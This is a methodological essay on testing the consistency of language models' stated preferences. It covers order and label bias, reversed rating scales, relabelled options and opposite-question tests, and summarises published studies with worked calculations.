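*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) provides evidence against the indifference reading. The researchers asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives from 11 countries, in both directions, on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. It chose the middle in every comparison. Without that option, it ranked some countries above others. If GPT-4o expressed indifference by always choosing the same side, its answers in the two directions should have cancelled out and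 left the countries equal. This doesn't refute the claim for gifts, because the test used a rating scale instead of the letters "A" and "B", and the model may have chosen the middle to avoid a sensitive comparison. But it does show that declaring a tie and giving a constant answer are different behaviours in GPT-4o.

### Putting a price on a position

The car example can also measure position bias in dollars. As the sum rises from $1,000, GPT-4o switches from the car to the money somewhere between $1,000 and $3,000 when the money comes first, and somewhere between $3,000 and $10,000 when it comes second. At every sum between the two switching points, the model answers "A" in both orders.

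The utility of the car equals the utility of the money plus b at the lower switching point, and the utility of the money minus b at the higher one. The two amounts of money therefore differ in utility by 2b. Suppose the switching points are $2,000 and $6,000. If utility rises in proportion to money, the car is worth $4,000 and first place is worth $2,000. If utility rises with the logarithm of money, the car is worth about $3,460, and first place has the same effect as multiplying the amount of money by 1.73.

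Based on the three published amounts, the range could be anywhere from almost zero to almost $9,000 wide. A tester can narrow this uncertainty by bisection, asking each time about the middle of the remaining interval. Testing five more amounts in each order would locate the lower switching point to within about $60 and the upper one to within about $220.

This range also tests the indifference reading. If the model were strictly indifferent between the car and every sum from $2,000 to $6,000, it would also have to be indifferent between $2,000 and $6,000, which it surely is not. At most, the model finds the car and the money too close in value to distinguish, or has no ranking between them. A tester could learn more from the probabilities inside the range. If the model answers "A" to express no preference, the probability of "A" should stay high and flat across the range. If position is overriding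 a preference, the probability of choosing the money should rise steadily with the sum in both orders, even while "A" remains the more likely answer.

When options differ in several features, a tester can use statistics to estimate the effect of position as an amount of money. For *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Reusens, Goethals and colleagues had models choose between hotel rooms in 240 pairs, then swapped the rooms and asked again. They fitted a statistical model of the choices with a coefficient for each feature, including price, and a constant for being option B. Dividing the constant by the price coefficient, and adjusting for the spread of prices, gives the effect of position in Hong Kong dollars.

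For Llama 3.3 70B, being option A was worth about HK$960 in the first run and HK$660 in the second, when rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, it was worth roughly HK$100 and HK$150, about half as much as a harbour view. GPT-4o leaned towards option B by about HK$20 and HK$130, though only the second figure differed significantly from zero. GPT-4o leaned towards "A" in the *Utility Engineering* pairs, so it probably doesn't use "A" as a fixed code for indifference across tasks. Some smaller models, including Llama 3.2 3B, took the first room whatever it cost, so the method can't be used to estimate a price for them.

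*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) also found position bias in online shopping, when models picked a product from a grid of search results. For one agent in August 2025, the coefficients imply that a place in the top row offset a price about 17% higher. The same setup gave 40% in September, so estimates of position bias need a date as well as a model name.

### Order stability in 30 models

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* has the widest test of order. It offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts gave no time horizon, and others gave one between one month and 50 years. Each model answered 960 prompts, which covered both orders, two sets of labels and eight descriptions of the situation. The table gives order stability for four of the models.

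| Time horizon | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 1 month | 29% | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 23% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 65% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 years | 83% | 6% | 100% | 94% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 98% | 73% |

The rows for one, two and five years matter most, because only the six-month option can pay out in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 still chose the ten-year option in 47% to 53% of these prompts, because it almost always took whichever option came first. A tester who saw only that share might conclude that the model was unsure.

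This case is hard to explain as indifference. If the model were balanced between one option favoured by the deadline and another favoured by the larger reward, a larger reward should have tipped the balance, as $10,000 did for GPT-4o. But raising the reward from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference. The model seems to have chosen by position when it failed to work out which option met the deadline. With no deadline, the same model chose the ten-year option 96% of the time and rarely changed its answer with the order.

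Two stronger models showed the opposite weakness. With a deadline of one to five years, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably chose the option that could arrive in time. Without a deadline, Haiku chose the ten-year option 100% of the time when it came second and 23% when it came first. For Sonnet, the figures were 94% and 17%, respectively. Both models were mostly choosing the second option, so their averages of 62% and 55% don't establish a mild preference for waiting. The no-deadline question has no correct answer, so the models may be indifferent, or they may have a weak preference that the order of the options overrode.

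Mazeika and colleagues found that order effects became rarer as models grew. The newer results only partly agree. Claude Opus 4.7 was stable at every horizon, but GPT-5.4 changed its answer in about a quarter of the pairs at the 50-year horizon. A single stability score can't describe a model, because the same model can keep its answer on one question and follow the order of the options on a closely related one. The newer study also tested new labels, and most models' answers were almost perfectly stable under them at the six-month and ten-year horizons.

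### Averaging, randomising and offering a tie

Averaging over both orders is the standard remedy, and it usually works for ranking a long list of outcomes. It is less reliable for comparing groups of questions that differ in how strongly position affects them. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed experiments in which models chose between texts by people and texts by language models. Position decided between 8% and 84% of the items across 27 runs, with a median of 40%. Llama 3.1 70B appeared to favour its own product descriptions 20 percentage points less than those of other models. But position had decided 72% of the items with its own descriptions and 26% of the others, which pulled the score for its own descriptions closer to 50%. Among the items with the same winner in both orders, it favoured its own descriptions 2 points more than those of other models.

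A tester can avoid this problem by reporting order-sensitive pairs separately. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) does this in a benchmark that uses a judge's pairwise comparisons to measure how well models come up with research ideas. It fits a Bradley–Terry scale only to pairs with the same winner in both orders, lists the rest as comparisons the judge could not resolve, and counts the two orders of a pair as one observation. For preferences, though, dropping the unstable pairs removes mostly close ones, so a scale fitted to the rest will make the model look more decisive than it is.

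Randomising the order takes fewer calls, because the tester doesn't have to ask everything twice. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), judges scored texts against a list of possible scores, and the order of that list affected the result. Random and exactly balanced orderings agreed almost equally well with human ratings, and about three orderings gave most of the benefit. A fixed order did clearly worse only for strongly biased judges. Those results are averages over many items. For a single pair, random order adds noise. If a model always answers "A", 20 calls in balanced order give x a share of exactly 50%, while in random order that share has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The tester also needs to record the order used in each call, because the position bias can't be estimated without it.

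A third approach estimates the bias along with the utilities. *DIAL* (2026) adds an order term b to the Bradley–Terry model of each judge, so that the log odds of choosing x when it comes first are u(x) − u(y) + b. Asking one pair in both orders is enough to separate b from the utilities. A cycle of questions also works. If x comes before y in one question, y before z in the next and z before x in the third, the utilities cancel when the three log odds are added, and the sum is 3b. The method fails if, say, gifts always come first and policies always second, because a preference for gifts would then look the same as a bias towards the first option. It also assumes that b is the same for every pair. The 30-model results contradict this, since one model went from almost no order effect to a nearly total one when the deadline changed.

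None of these corrections makes the remaining answers consistent. Chawla and colleagues looked for circular preferences within a single fixed order. In every combination of model and task, they still found significantly more circular preferences than a single noisy ranking would produce.

Telling the model to ignore position helps only somewhat. In the shopping experiments, the instruction cut the price advantage of the top row from 40% to 23%, but it also made one column of the grid more attractive.

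Offering a tie is the only one of these remedies that directly tests the indifference claim. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) lets a judge answer "no preference", asks in both orders, and keeps a verdict only if the two answers agree. When they disagree, it picks a winner at random. That suits a tournament, which needs a winner, but a tester studying preferences should keep the disagreements. If GPT-4o answers "no preference" between the car and $3,000 in both orders, that supports the indifference reading. If it still answers "A" both times with a tie on offer, indifference is a poor explanation, because the model no longer has to express it by always answering "A". To check that the model isn't just avoiding the question, the tester can raise the sum to $10,000 and see whether it switches from the tie to the money.

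## Renaming the options and reversing the rating scale

The usual template always labels the first option "A", so swapping the order of the options cannot separate position bias from label bias, which is a preference for the letter itself. To separate them, a tester needs some prompts in which "B" comes first.

### Separating the letter from the position

A tester can swap the letters and keep the outcomes in the same order, or swap the order and let each outcome keep its letter. Using every combination of order and lettering gives four prompts for each pair. The table shows what three simple programs would choose.

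| Prompt | Program that picks the first option | Program that answers "A" | Program that prefers x |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: x, then B: y | x | x | x |
| A: y, then B: x | y | y | x |
| B: x, then A: y | x | y | x |
| B: y, then A: x | y | x | x |

The first two programs give the same answers in the top two rows, which make up the ordinary swap, and differ only in the bottom two. The label bias is the share of answers for x when x is called "A", minus the share when x is called "B". The position bias is the share for x when x is listed first, minus the share when x is listed second. With 100 calls per prompt and a near-even split, each difference has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the same 400 calls measure both. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) extends this design to the words "yes" and "no".

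*MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, keeps the options in the same order and changes only their labels. One condition replaces the letters with numbers, and another reverses the letters. The reversal is the better test because numbering still gives the first option a label that suggests first place, "1" instead of "A".

### Letters or positions?

The best-known early experiment is by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They gave 20 models exam questions. Because these questions have right answers, a model that tends to pick "C" is more accurate when "C" is correct. The researchers grouped the questions by the letter of the correct answer, calculated accuracy for each group, and used the standard deviation of those accuracies to measure bias.

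For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, this figure was 5.5 percentage points with ordinary letters and 5.1 when the letters appeared in shuffled order, so that "B" might come first. It fell to 1.0 when the options had no letters and the model wrote out its answer. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the bias came mainly from the letters. But removing letters also changes the task, and some models, including Llama 30B and Falcon 40B, still had a pronounced position bias without them. In two Llama 2 models, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on two of the three benchmarks, perhaps because the effects of letter and position had been offsetting each other.

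Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, varied order and labels independently. They showed a 2023 version of GPT-4 three sets of items, such as countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. GPT-4 chose the set labelled "B" over the set labelled "C" 74% of the time, and chose whichever of the two was listed first 63% of the time. In the most natural version of the prompt, where "B" came before "C" and the question asked for the closer set, it chose "B" 92% of the time.

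Replacing the letters with symbols such as % and * reduced the label bias, and GPT-4 chose % over * only 54% of the time. But it chose the first option 73% of the time with symbols, up from 54% with letters. It seems to have relied more on position when the labels gave it less basis for choosing. Telling it that the order and labels were random did not help, while averaging over the full set of prompts removed both biases. The letters may also have carried some meaning in this task, since the reference set was called "A" and B is closer to A in the alphabet than C is.

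Newer results are mixed. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model picked from a list of images labelled with two-character codes unrelated to their order, instead of letters. It still chose the first image in 52% of calls, compared with 28% expected from an even spread, so the letter "A" was not the cause. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), whose models include GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that changing which letter stood for which verdict had no effect. By contrast, *GYROval* cites a study in which 43 models favoured "A" even after the researchers randomised the order of the options. If "A" stayed at the top of the list, though, that result cannot show whether the models favoured the letter or the position.

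Solved examples in a prompt can create their own label bias. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built 1,000 questions and their answers out of random words and marked one of four answers correct at random, so a model should score 25%. With five solved examples in the prompt, some models scored above 95%, because the correct answer was in the same position in the examples and in the question. Replacing the letters with identical dashes and asking for the full text of the answer brought several models close to 25%. A tester studying preferences should therefore leave out solved examples or balance the correct letters across them.

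### Relabelled options in two preference studies

In the label check that gave high correlations for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Mazeika and colleagues used seven pairs of labels: A/B, C/D, X/Y, 1/2, One/Two, Red/Blue and Alpha/Beta. For comparison, they included random utilities, which should correlate with nothing. A second run with the original labels would have been a more useful baseline.

The high correlations show that the averaged ranking does not depend much on which labels the tester chooses, but they don't rule out label bias. Because the scales average over both orders, each outcome gets each label half the time, and a constant pull towards "A" or "Red" mostly cancels out.

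Answers on close pairs can change even when the utilities measured under the old and new labels are highly correlated. Suppose the utilities of 500 outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and new labels shift each utility by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The old and new utilities correlate at 0.98. But two outcomes that were originally 0.1 apart reverse order 36% of the time, while two that were 1 apart reverse about once in 5,000 cases. Across all 124,750 pairs, about 6% reverse, or roughly 7,800. The correlation is still high because it mostly reflects large differences in utility.

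Uniformly stretching or shrinking the scale also leaves a correlation unchanged. If new labels halved every gap on a Bradley–Terry scale, the correlation between the old and new scores would be exactly 1, but an outcome that had won 88% of its comparisons with another would now win 73%. Studies of whether individual preferences survive relabelling should report the share of pairs that keep the same winner, separately for close and distant pairs.

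*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* compares individual answers to prompts that differ only in their option labels. Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed the labels from a/b to x/y for 30 models, keeping the order, reward, deadline and description fixed. Each model answered 48 such pairs of prompts at each time horizon. Several model families were less stable at horizons between one and five years than at six months or ten years.

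Changing the labels made almost no difference for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, even at the horizons where the model followed the order of the options. This rules out a bias toward the letter "a" specifically. But "x" comes before "y" just as "a" comes before "b", so a model that always chose the alphabetically earlier label would also be unaffected by the change. Listing "b" before "a" would show whether the model does this.

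### Reversing a rating scale

Surveys often ask for a rating instead of a choice, and the numbers on the scale then act as labels. Khan and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. In one version, 1 meant "Very important" and 4 meant "Not at all important". The other version reversed the phrases but kept the numbers in place.

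To compare the two versions, a tester must convert the answers to the same scale, so that a 3 on the reversed scale counts as a 2 on the original. A model that always answers "3" then gets 3 in one version and 2 in the other. The average is 2.5, the midpoint of the scale, which looks like a moderate opinion. As with an order swap, the tester should report the difference as well as the average.

All five models gave significantly different answers when the scale changed direction, and also when they had to reply with only a number, such as "2", instead of the phrase "Rather important". On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. That is about a third of one step on a four-point scale (0.333). The paper's formula would halve the difference between two equally large groups, so the actual shifts may be twice the reported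 size. Still, 0.114 is a low threshold, because national averages lie close together when each one combines many people who disagree. A shift larger than 0.114 may be small compared with the differences between individuals.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found a larger shift of about 0.20 when it flipped the response scale, with answers moving towards the options listed later. In *Stance Drift* (2026), reversing the answers affected some responses but moved the summary score only from 0.570 to 0.584, so an overall result can be stable even when individual answers change.

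*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model can attach a preference to a number. The researchers trained three open models on survey answers, varying the share that matched the majority view of one group, such as Democrats. Under the original format, more Democratic answers in training made the models agree with Democrats more often. When the researchers reversed the order of the scale's phrases but kept the numbers ascending, the effect reversed in most cases. The models had apparently learned which numbers to choose at least as much as which opinions to hold. Replacing the numbers with letters weakened the effect of the training, and the drop was large for most training methods.

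Ordinary chat models showed a milder form of the problem. Liu and colleagues gave three of them the same questions in five formats. On average, answers in the reversed format differed from those in the other four on 47% to 51% of questions, compared with 36% to 39% for the original format.

These experiments change both the number and the position of each phrase. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) likewise keeps the numbers in place and reverses the phrases. To isolate the effect of the number, a tester can also print the list backwards with each phrase keeping its number, from "4: Not at all important" down to "1: Very important". If the answers change under the usual reversal but not under this one, the number caused the change. The model may also misread the scale, because people often use high numbers for "more". It might answer "4" to mean "very important" when 4 means the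 opposite, even though its preference may be stable.

Reversing a scale is different from using reverse-keyed questionnaire items, which change the statement itself so that agreement indicates less of a trait. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) uses reverse-keyed items with 56 models.

### Comparing, rating and answering freely

Khan and colleagues also changed the kind of answer they asked for. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters as pairs that expressed opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. The five models then either compared the two letters on one scale or rated each letter separately. In further tests, they varied the length of the scale and whether the model had to give reasons first. The table summarises the effects across six cultural dimensions.

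| Change of format | Smallest effect | Largest effect | Dimensions significant at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing or rating separately | 0.025 | 0.168 | 3 of 6 |
| Four, five or six points | 0.031 | 0.088 | 4 of 6 |
| Reasons first or no reasons | 0.015 | 0.770 | 3 of 6 |

The scale-length row measures the spread among three averages, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others. For the contrast between comparing options and rating them, possible scores range from −1 to 1, so even the largest effect is modest. Giving reasons had a much larger effect, especially on long-term versus short-term orientation, so a preference measured without reasoning may not carry over to models that reason first.

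Adding answer options can also change the result. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their stated preferences. The share of these neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100% across models. A forced choice would have recorded a preference in every case.

Answer format can affect a model's response even when the text settles the answer. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) described a girl who found a maths class too easy and a boy who was afraid of failing it, then asked who was bad at maths. Gemma 3 12B chose "Undetermined" from a list, strongly disagreed on a rating scale that the boy was bad at maths, and answered "The boy" in free text. These answers can't all reflect one judgement about the boy. Among three small models, changing the format sometimes reversed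 which one appeared more biased.

### Names that carry meaning

If a model changes its answer after the options are relabelled, that counts as inconsistency only if the new labels add no relevant information. "A" and "X" add none in most questions, but "Red" and "Blue" might, because they are the colours of the two main American parties and some of the outcomes in *Utility Engineering* are government policies. Names inside an outcome usually carry much more meaning than the labels in front of it.

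Mazeika and colleagues report that some models value themselves over humans, but this finding depends on what the prompt calls the model. An outside tester asked GPT-4o-mini about years of healthy life for different recipients. The model valued these years much more for "you" than for "you (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)", and much less still for "an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture".

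The lowest value may be consistent with the other two, because "an AI assistant" could be a different assistant, and an agent can coherently care more about itself than about another system of the same kind. The gap between the two versions of "you" is more suspicious, because both seem to refer to the model that is answering. But GPT-4o-mini may have answered the plain "you" version as if the question addressed a person, for whom a year of healthy life has a clear meaning. It is much less clear what such a year would mean for an AI system, so the words in brackets may change the outcome as well as the name.

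People face the same issue. Someone who would lend money to her cousin but not to a stranger on the phone is not inconsistent if she doesn't know the stranger is her cousin. Once she knows, she has to treat the two descriptions alike or point to a relevant difference.

A tester can add a sentence to every GPT-4o-mini prompt saying that "you" means the AI assistant now answering, and explaining what a year of healthy life would mean for it. If the gap between the two versions of "you" disappears, the model was probably interpreting them as different recipients. If the gap remains, the model is assigning different values to the same outcome under two names, and neither value can be used as a measure of how much it values itself.

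## Asking the opposite question

Asking which of two outcomes is worse, after asking which is better, is a test of procedure invariance. It can expose choices that depend on some feature unrelated to how good an outcome is. For example, swapping and renaming the options cannot catch a program that always picks the longer description, but this test can, because the program would pick the same outcome both times, whereas a respondent with a preference would switch.

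### What a consistent respondent must answer

| Question | Opposite question | Consistent answers | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two outcomes is better? | Which is worse? | A different outcome each time | The two are tied |
| Which of two outcomes do you choose? | Which do you reject? | A different outcome each time | The two are tied |
| Do you approve? | Do you oppose? | "Yes" to exactly one | "No" to both if neutral |
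| Should she do it? | Should she refrain? | "Yes" to exactly one | "No" to both if the act is optional |
| Which answers are correct? | Which are incorrect? | Every answer on exactly one list | An answer is partly correct |
| Rank from best to worst | Rank from worst to best | The same list backwards | Some items are tied |

With three or more outcomes, "best" and "worst" are no longer exact opposites, because knowing the worst outcome doesn't settle which of the others is best.

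For a yes-or-no question, let a be the probability of "yes" to "do you approve?" and o the probability of "yes" to "do you oppose?" If the respondent must do one or the other, consistency requires a + o = 1. As with an order swap, two numbers summarise the pair:

stance = (a + 1 − o) / 2

lean towards "yes" = a + o − 1

If a model says "yes" to the first question 70% of the time and to the second 50% of the time, its stance is 60% in favour and it leans towards "yes" by 20 points.

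When a model is asked both a question and its opposite, a lean towards "yes" is always inconsistent, because the model sometimes both approves and opposes the same plan. A lean towards "no" can be legitimate, since someone with no opinion of a plan neither approves nor opposes it. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) points out that "she should do it" and "she should not do it" are contraries, which means that both can be false but not both true. A tester can remove this middle position by asking about two actions that cover every possibility, such as leaving and staying, or can measure how often the model takes it by allowing "neither" as an answer.

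### A pull towards "no" in moral dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) report the best-known experiment in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They gave moral dilemmas to people and to four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the method with someone who is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. One version asks "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" and the other asks whether you stay in the meeting rather than help. Answering "no" to both is contradictory because the person must either leave or stay, while answering "no" to leaving and "yes" to staying expresses a consistent preference for inaction.

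Cheung and colleagues found both patterns. In the first study, with 285 people and 22 dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In the second, with 474 people and logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas, most of the models also leaned towards "no". The third, with 491 people, found the same in everyday dilemmas from the internet forum Reddit. According to 404 Media, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models. The abstract of an earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists GPT-4o as an exception to the lean towards "no".

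404 Media paraphrases the Reddit questions as whether the writer is in the wrong for doing something and whether they are in the wrong for not doing it. A respondent could consistently answer "no" to both, because it is possible that neither choice is wrong. That reasoning does not apply to the questions about leaving and staying.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a fourth study, in which researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version with chatbot training leaned strongly towards "no". The version trained only to predict text did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that chatbot training caused the lean. However, a model that answers almost at random has no lean either, so the comparison is convincing only if the text-prediction version gave meaningful answers.

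### Did a second study find the same pull?

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, a habit called acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for it on nine classification tasks using legal texts. In the neutral version of one task, the model had to call a contract clause "valid" or "void". Other versions asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concluded that in English, models lean towards "no" whether that answer expresses agreement or disagreement, but found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

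The published counts for the 3,394 English questions do not support this conclusion for the opposite pair. The table shows how often each model answered "yes" to the two versions, and the lean, calculated from unrounded shares.

| Model | "Yes" to "do you agree?" | "Yes" to "do you disagree?" | Lean towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | +26 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | +20 points |
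| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | +28 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | +30 points |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −2 points |

Four of the models lean towards "yes", and GPT-4o is almost balanced, though contradictions in opposite directions could be cancelling out in its totals. Braun reached a different result because he compared every count of "no" with how often the model chose the second verdict, such as "void", in the neutral version. That comparison is right for "do you agree?", where "no" means "void", but not for "do you disagree?", where "no" means "valid". All five models answered "no" to "do you disagree?" less often than they chose the first verdict, such as "valid", in the neutral version.

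The counts shift from the first verdict to the second under both wordings. Position bias could explain part of this shift. The neutral version always listed the first verdict first, so a model that favours the first option would choose that verdict less often when the question didn't list the two verdicts.

### Correct and incorrect answers

When a question has a right answer, a lack of settled values cannot explain why a model contradicts itself. *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (Ahn and Yin, 2025) tested six models on problems with four or five possible answers, asking once for the correct answers and once for the incorrect ones. One problem was to find the largest whole number n for which 101 × n² is at most 10,000. GPT-4 correctly chose 9, then included 9 in its list of incorrect answers.

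The researchers removed the options on the "incorrect" list and compared the rest with the "correct" list. Their inconsistency score is 0% when the two sets match and 100% when they have nothing in common. The score averaged 40% for GPT-4, 60% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 80% for Llama 3 8B across three sets of problems.

The inconsistency score is one minus F1, where F1 is twice the number of answers the two sets share divided by their total size. A model can score badly on this measure without contradicting itself. Suppose it picks the right answer out of five and then, asked for the incorrect ones, names only one of the other four. The two replies are compatible, but the second leaves four answers not ruled out, so F1 is 2/5 and the inconsistency score is 60%. Ahn and Yin also report that the open models often gave empty or invalid replies, which the score penalises. The share of problems on which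 a model contradicted itself is therefore probably lower than the scores suggest.

*When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures inconsistency more simply, as the share of items for which a model's answers to two opposite questions conflict. Fourteen models judged 3,300 items for truthfulness, toxicity, grammar or help with a prohibited goal. For each item, the model answered a positive question, such as "Is this response toxic?", and a negative one, such as "Is this response non-toxic?"

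| Judge | Average inconsistency |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.7% |

Random answers would conflict half the time, so the smallest Llama did worse than chance. It mostly gave the same answer to both questions, as if the "non-" were not there. Its overall lean towards "yes" was only 0.2 points, so it must have repeated "yes" on some items or tasks and "no" on others.

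The rates for the GPT-5 models are low enough that randomness could explain them. If 3% of a judge's answers are random slips, its answers to opposite questions will conflict on about 5.8% of items. To rule this out, a tester would have to ask the positive question twice and count how often the two answers conflict.

Wording also affects results in other factual tests. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) found that the wording of simple number comparisons pushed models' errors in a predictable direction. *FramingQA* (2026) asked nine models the same questions in plain, negated and leading forms, and found that a model could have high average accuracy but almost no robustness across the forms.

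### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 23 models on 14 ethical dilemmas in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with the statement that he should rob the store and, in another version, with the statement that he should not. They answered each version 30 times. The researchers counted disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the action.

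| Models | Agree with "should" | Agree with "should not" | Endorsement under "should not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 29% | 20% | 80% |
| US commercial models | 25% | 60% | 40% |
| Chinese commercial models | 31% | 73% | 27% |

By this count, the small open models endorsed an action 29% of the time when asked whether someone should do it, and 80% of the time when asked whether someone should not do it. The raw answers are less dramatic, since these models usually disagreed with both statements. They may have ignored the "not", been drawn to the word "disagree", or considered the action optional.

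In their companion study, Elkins and Chun had two people read 198 responses, including the reasons the models gave after their decisions. Only one response called the action permissible but not required, so that view doesn't explain the rise in endorsement. Of the 102 responses the automatic count treated as endorsements, 39 were not, and 25 of those argued against the action. For example, a model might disagree that the man should not rob the store and then explain why robbery is wrong. It seems to have used "disagree" to reject the robbery rather than the statement. Weighted to represent the full set of responses, the readers' judgments showed support for the action in 34% of responses to "should" and 26% of responses to "should not", so the large rise in endorsement disappeared.

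The change in wording still affected individual models and dilemmas. On the robbery question, US commercial models agreed with "should" 40% of the time and with "should not" 2%. Elkins and Chun also measured the gap between each model's highest and lowest endorsement rates across four wordings. The gap averaged 71 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 18 for GPT-5.1. Turning on reasoning cut the gap from 47 to 20 for Grok 4.1. However, two of the four wordings add a goal and a condition, as in "not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store", so these gaps are not due to negation alone.

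### Choosing, rejecting and ranking backwards

A tester can reverse a question without using "not" by asking which option the model would reject. Suppose one job offers very high pay and very long hours, and another is average on both. A model that looks for advantages when choosing and for drawbacks when rejecting will name the first job both times, even though it understands both questions.

*DeFrame* (2026), a study of social bias, mentions earlier work in which prompts worded in terms of acceptance changed models' outputs. But little or no published work seems to ask current models both which of two outcomes they would choose and which they would reject. The test would be easy to add to a pairwise study. A tester would ask both questions in both orders, then add the share of calls that choose a given job to the share that reject it. The total should be 100%. If the model chooses the demanding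 job in 60% of calls and rejects it in 55%, the extra 15 points measure how much the job's extreme features lead the model to name it whichever question is asked.

In an older version of the test, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) asked five models to rank the four options in each of 1,140 exam questions, first from best to worst and then from worst to best (*Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*). GPT-4o's two rankings agreed on the position of all four options 45% of the time, and the other models' rankings did so 28% to 34% of the time. Two random rankings would agree 4% of the time.

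GPT-4o kept the same option at the top in 85% of cases, so most of its changes were further down. An exam question has one right answer, and there is often no reason to rank one wrong answer above another. GPT-4o may therefore have had a stable choice of best option but no stable ranking of the rest. A tester who reverses a ranking of outcomes should report agreement separately for the top, middle and bottom of the list.

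### Misread negation or no settled view?

A model can contradict itself because it misreads the negative question, because it is biased towards one answer word, or because it has no settled view. These causes should produce different results when the tester varies how strongly the model favours one side.

A model that ignores "not" answers "should" and "should not" as if they were the same question. If it agrees with each 90% of the time, it leans towards "agree" by 80 points. If it agrees 10% of the time, it leans towards "disagree" by 80 points, and if it agrees half the time, it has no lean. The error is therefore largest on the questions where the model's view is strongest.

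A pull towards the word "yes" produces a larger lean when the model's preference is weaker. Suppose the pull adds 1 to the log odds of "yes" for both a question and its opposite. If the model is otherwise evenly split, it will say "yes" to each version 73% of the time. The two rates add up to 146%, which is a lean of 46 points above 100%. If its preference amounts to 3 on the log-odds scale, the rates are 98% and 12%, and the lean is only 10 points.

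| | Ignores "not" | Pull towards a word | No settled view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy factual questions | Large lean | Small lean | Small lean |
| Dilemmas with a strong view | Large lean | Small lean | Does not apply |
| Close dilemmas | Small lean | Large lean, same direction | Direction changes with the wording |
| Replacing or explaining "not" | Lean shrinks | Lean remains | Answers may move either way |

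To use these predictions, a tester needs to ask each version several times and also measure the model's view without using negation. For example, the model could rate the two actions or choose between them, with each action listed first in half the trials.

There is good evidence that small and older models misread the opposite question. Llama 3 8B did reasonably well when Ahn and Yin asked for correct answers and much worse when they asked for incorrect ones. GPT-4 was less inconsistent when told that incorrect options are those that differ from the correct ones. Ahn and Yin also report a correlation of 0.67 between inconsistency and errors on a separate test of negation, but this is weak evidence because it is based on only six models.

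Misreading is a less complete explanation for newer models. GPT-5 mini gave conflicting answers on only 5.7% of the items that Hwang and colleagues had it judge, so it can usually handle a negative question. But in the companion study by Elkins and Chun, its endorsement of an action varied by an average of 33 percentage points across the four wordings. The comparison is imperfect because the measures differ and the dilemmas included more complicated sentences. Gaps also varied with the subject of the dilemma, averaging 65 points for financial dilemmas and 36 for medical ones, although the "not" was the same in both. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* separates several of these causes and finds that the form of the answer still affects ten newer models.

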